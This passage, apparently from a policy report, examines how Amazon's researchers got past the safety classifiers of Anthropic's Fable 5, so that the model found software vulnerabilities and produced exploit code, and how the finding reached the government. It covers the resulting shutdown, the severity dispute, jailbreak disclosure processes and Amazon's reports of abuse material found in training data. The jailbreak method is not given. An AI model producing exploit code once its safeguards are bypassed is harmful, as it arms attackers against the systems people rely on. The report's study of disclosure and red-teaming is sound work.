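Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for hacking help and answers that seem to provide it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers found a way to bypass these safeguards. The model identified some software vulnerabilities for the researchers and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one.

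*The week that changed AI*, a Fortune article by Herrera and Nolan (2026), gives the fullest account of what Amazon did next. They report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Jassy brought up the flaw with White House officials during a call already scheduled about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat of AI-powered cyberattacks to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

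Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

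Only part of this sequence is on the record. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote publicly that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak. Sacks did not name the partner. The same article summarises a Wall Street Journal report on Jassy's conversation with Bessent. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites one unnamed person who said Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns.

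| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers found the bypass | On record, from Anthropic |
| Amazon notified Anthropic | Reported by Herrera and Nolan; Anthropic had reviewed a report by 12 June but did not say how it got it |
| A trusted partner took a jailbreak to the government | On record, from Sacks |
| Jassy raised the flaw with White House officials and Bessent | Unnamed sources |
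| At least five other companies called officials | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| The government imposed export controls on 12 June | On record, from Anthropic |

Amazon did not confirm or deny any of it. Its spokesperson told reporters that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon does not share details of such discussions. Even so, the public statements by Sacks and Anthropic match closely enough to make it very likely that Amazon gave the government the information. The evidence for Jassy's personal involvement comes from unnamed sources, although several news organisations reported it separately.

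Accounts differ on whether Amazon volunteered the warning. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Politico quoted a source who claimed the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. This is hard to reconcile with Jassy raising the issue by chance on an unrelated call, though officials could have asked Amazon's researchers without Jassy knowing. Answering a government's question would still be information sharing, but it would be weaker evidence that Amazon shares such findings on its own initiative.

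Amazon's warning was probably not the only cause of the export controls. Axios reported that the other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name the companies or describe what they had found. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration was also in a long dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

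### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small older models. It believed the bypass had only given access to routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Anthropic had set them to refuse many harmless requests so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

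Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-authored the international standards for disclosing software flaws, agreed. Anthropic had privately sent her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. She concluded that the behaviour was valuable to defenders and that Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, though she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

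Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other models posed less of a threat because they did not match Mythos's capabilities. By this reasoning, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards mattered more than a large one in a weaker model, because it gave access to more dangerous capabilities. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness".

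Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this claim. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic's argument is stronger on the public evidence. It named the models it had tested. The government published no technical case and, according to Anthropic, had given the company only verbal evidence by 12 June. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Amazon could have helped settle the dispute by publishing its researchers' assessment with the method removed.

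The pledge covers attempts to circumvent safeguards whether or not they achieve anything dangerous, so it covers the finding even if Anthropic was right about how severe it was. The severity does affect whether a telephone call to the Treasury Secretary was a sensible way to pass the finding on.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Herrera and Nolan. The Next Web reports that Anthropic committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. AWS also sold access to Fable 5 through Bedrock and a second service (AWS, 2026), so the shutdown cut off AWS's own customers.

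These ties make a purely commercial motive less plausible, since Amazon stood to lose from damage to Anthropic. They also explain why Amazon would test the model, because a cloud company that offers a model to banks and public agencies needs to know what its customers, or someone who steals a customer's account, could do with it. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic as a developer, and The Next Web worried that a cloud provider able to prompt export controls against a company it hosts had gained a new way to harm a competitor. There is no evidence that Amazon intended this. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to controls, and reported that Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations.

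The outcome could discourage other companies from sharing. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could make AI developers less open with the government about their models. Anthropic had been fairly open. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic gave officials a preview of the model shortly after an executive order of 2 June on advanced AI. The firm questions how voluntary the government's pre-release review can be when export controls may follow.

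### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without a deal. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and access returned the next day.

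Meanwhile, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. By Anthropic's count, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, wrote that Amazon's AI red team worked with Anthropic to improve the protections. She endorsed the result, saying it gives adversaries no significant new capabilities. She did not mention Amazon's report or the company's contact with the government.

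This is the clearest known case of information from Amazon changing another developer's safeguards. It is less certain whether the change made anyone safer. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers could meanwhile keep using other models.

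### A warning without a set route

The pledge did not specify who should receive a warning, how serious a flaw had to be, or whether a company should tell the developer or the government first. Amazon was therefore free to take a jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary. CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, would have been a more obvious recipient, because its staff could have reproduced the finding and compared it with other models' behavior. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

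Amazon reportedly notified Anthropic, in line with responsible disclosure, but Jassy called officials only two days after Fable 5 was released, which left Anthropic very little time to respond first. Amazon might reply that the flaw's national security implications justified the speed, but there is no agreed threshold for judging whether they did.

There is no public sign that Amazon used the Frontier Model Forum's channel. Amazon could have sent the report to Anthropic, a fellow member, under the 2025 sharing agreement, but neither company's posts about restoring Fable 5 mention the Forum. The agreement excludes governments, so Amazon could not have used it to send the warning to Bessent.

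Amazon was unusually well placed to be heard because its chief executive could telephone a cabinet secretary. Gleave explains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that few developers offer outsiders a clear way to report a jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, and reports that even with those contacts, the developers dispute how severe a flaw is and decide for themselves when to fix it. Amazon met the same disagreement over severity.

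While Fable 5 was still offline, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a standing process for receiving reports of jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models, judge their severity and coordinate who should know. Under such a process, officials would have had a technical assessment before deciding whether to restrict Fable 5.

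The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 on four measures:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the scoring stops and Anthropic classes the finding as informational. Amazon's finding would probably be classed this way if Anthropic's tests were sound. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential also scores zero on the last measure, so private reporting lowers the rating. The scale is an early draft that doesn't bind companies or governments, and the two sides in June would still have disagreed about the first measure. Anthropic separately promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks.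 In its post, Amazon welcomed the draft but did not make a similar promise.

### Reports of abuse material in training data

Amazon's largest known transfer of AI-related information went to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which the US Congress established to receive tips about child sexual abuse. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (January 2026) reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered to improve its models. Amazon removed the material before training. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, all of Amazon's reports to NCMEC concerned matches with known images of real victims, so they are not evidence that Amazon's models had generated abuse images.

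NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, almost three-quarters, and these contained "no actionable information". In 2024, Amazon and all its subsidiaries had made only 64,195 reports of any kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, called Amazon "an outlier" and questioned where the data had come from. Amazon did not disclose its sources, so investigators had little to help them find perpetrators or protect victims.

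In its reply, printed in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon described its scanning as deliberately cautious and said it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM. It added that these safeguards "cannot provide the same detail" as tools for consumer services. This is partly reasonable, because when a user uploads an illegal image to a consumer service, the company may have an account to report, whereas a scan of training data may reveal no user. But some of Amazon's data came from the public web, and for those images the address of the page would give investigators somewhere to start. Amazon did not explain in its reply why it could not supply those addresses.

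Child abuse material is a trust and safety risk, so it falls within the broadest category in the White House pledge. The reports are still weak evidence that Amazon kept the pledge, because US law requires cloud providers and other online companies to report suspected material to NCMEC regardless of any pledge. The number of reports is also a poor measure of their value. NCMEC could do almost nothing with 1.1 million reports, while Amazon's single warning about Fable 5 led Anthropic to change a safeguard within weeks.

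### Other contact with governments

In Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center, Schrantz cited the US cybersecurity agency's AI initiative. This adds little evidence of direct disclosure. Helping to design a reporting channel is useful, but Amazon gave no example of a risk it had reported through one.

A testing agreement with CAISI would be stronger evidence, because it could give the government non-public information about Amazon's own models. The warning about Fable 5 revealed a weakness in a competitor's product, and it is harder for a company to disclose weaknesses in its own. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreements with CAISI by May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier ones with its predecessor. It is unclear whether Amazon has an agreement with CAISI. Schrantz did not mention one in January 2025, and neither did Herzog in writing about Fable 5.

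In September 2026, during a wider argument in the industry about safety, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that developers should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but did not call for a slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). The spokesperson was stating a policy, not warning of a particular risk.

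Some reporting is now compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A similar California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Both laws apply to Amazon if it has trained models on that scale. Neither would have required Amazon to report the flaw in Fable 5, because both place the duty on the model's developer.
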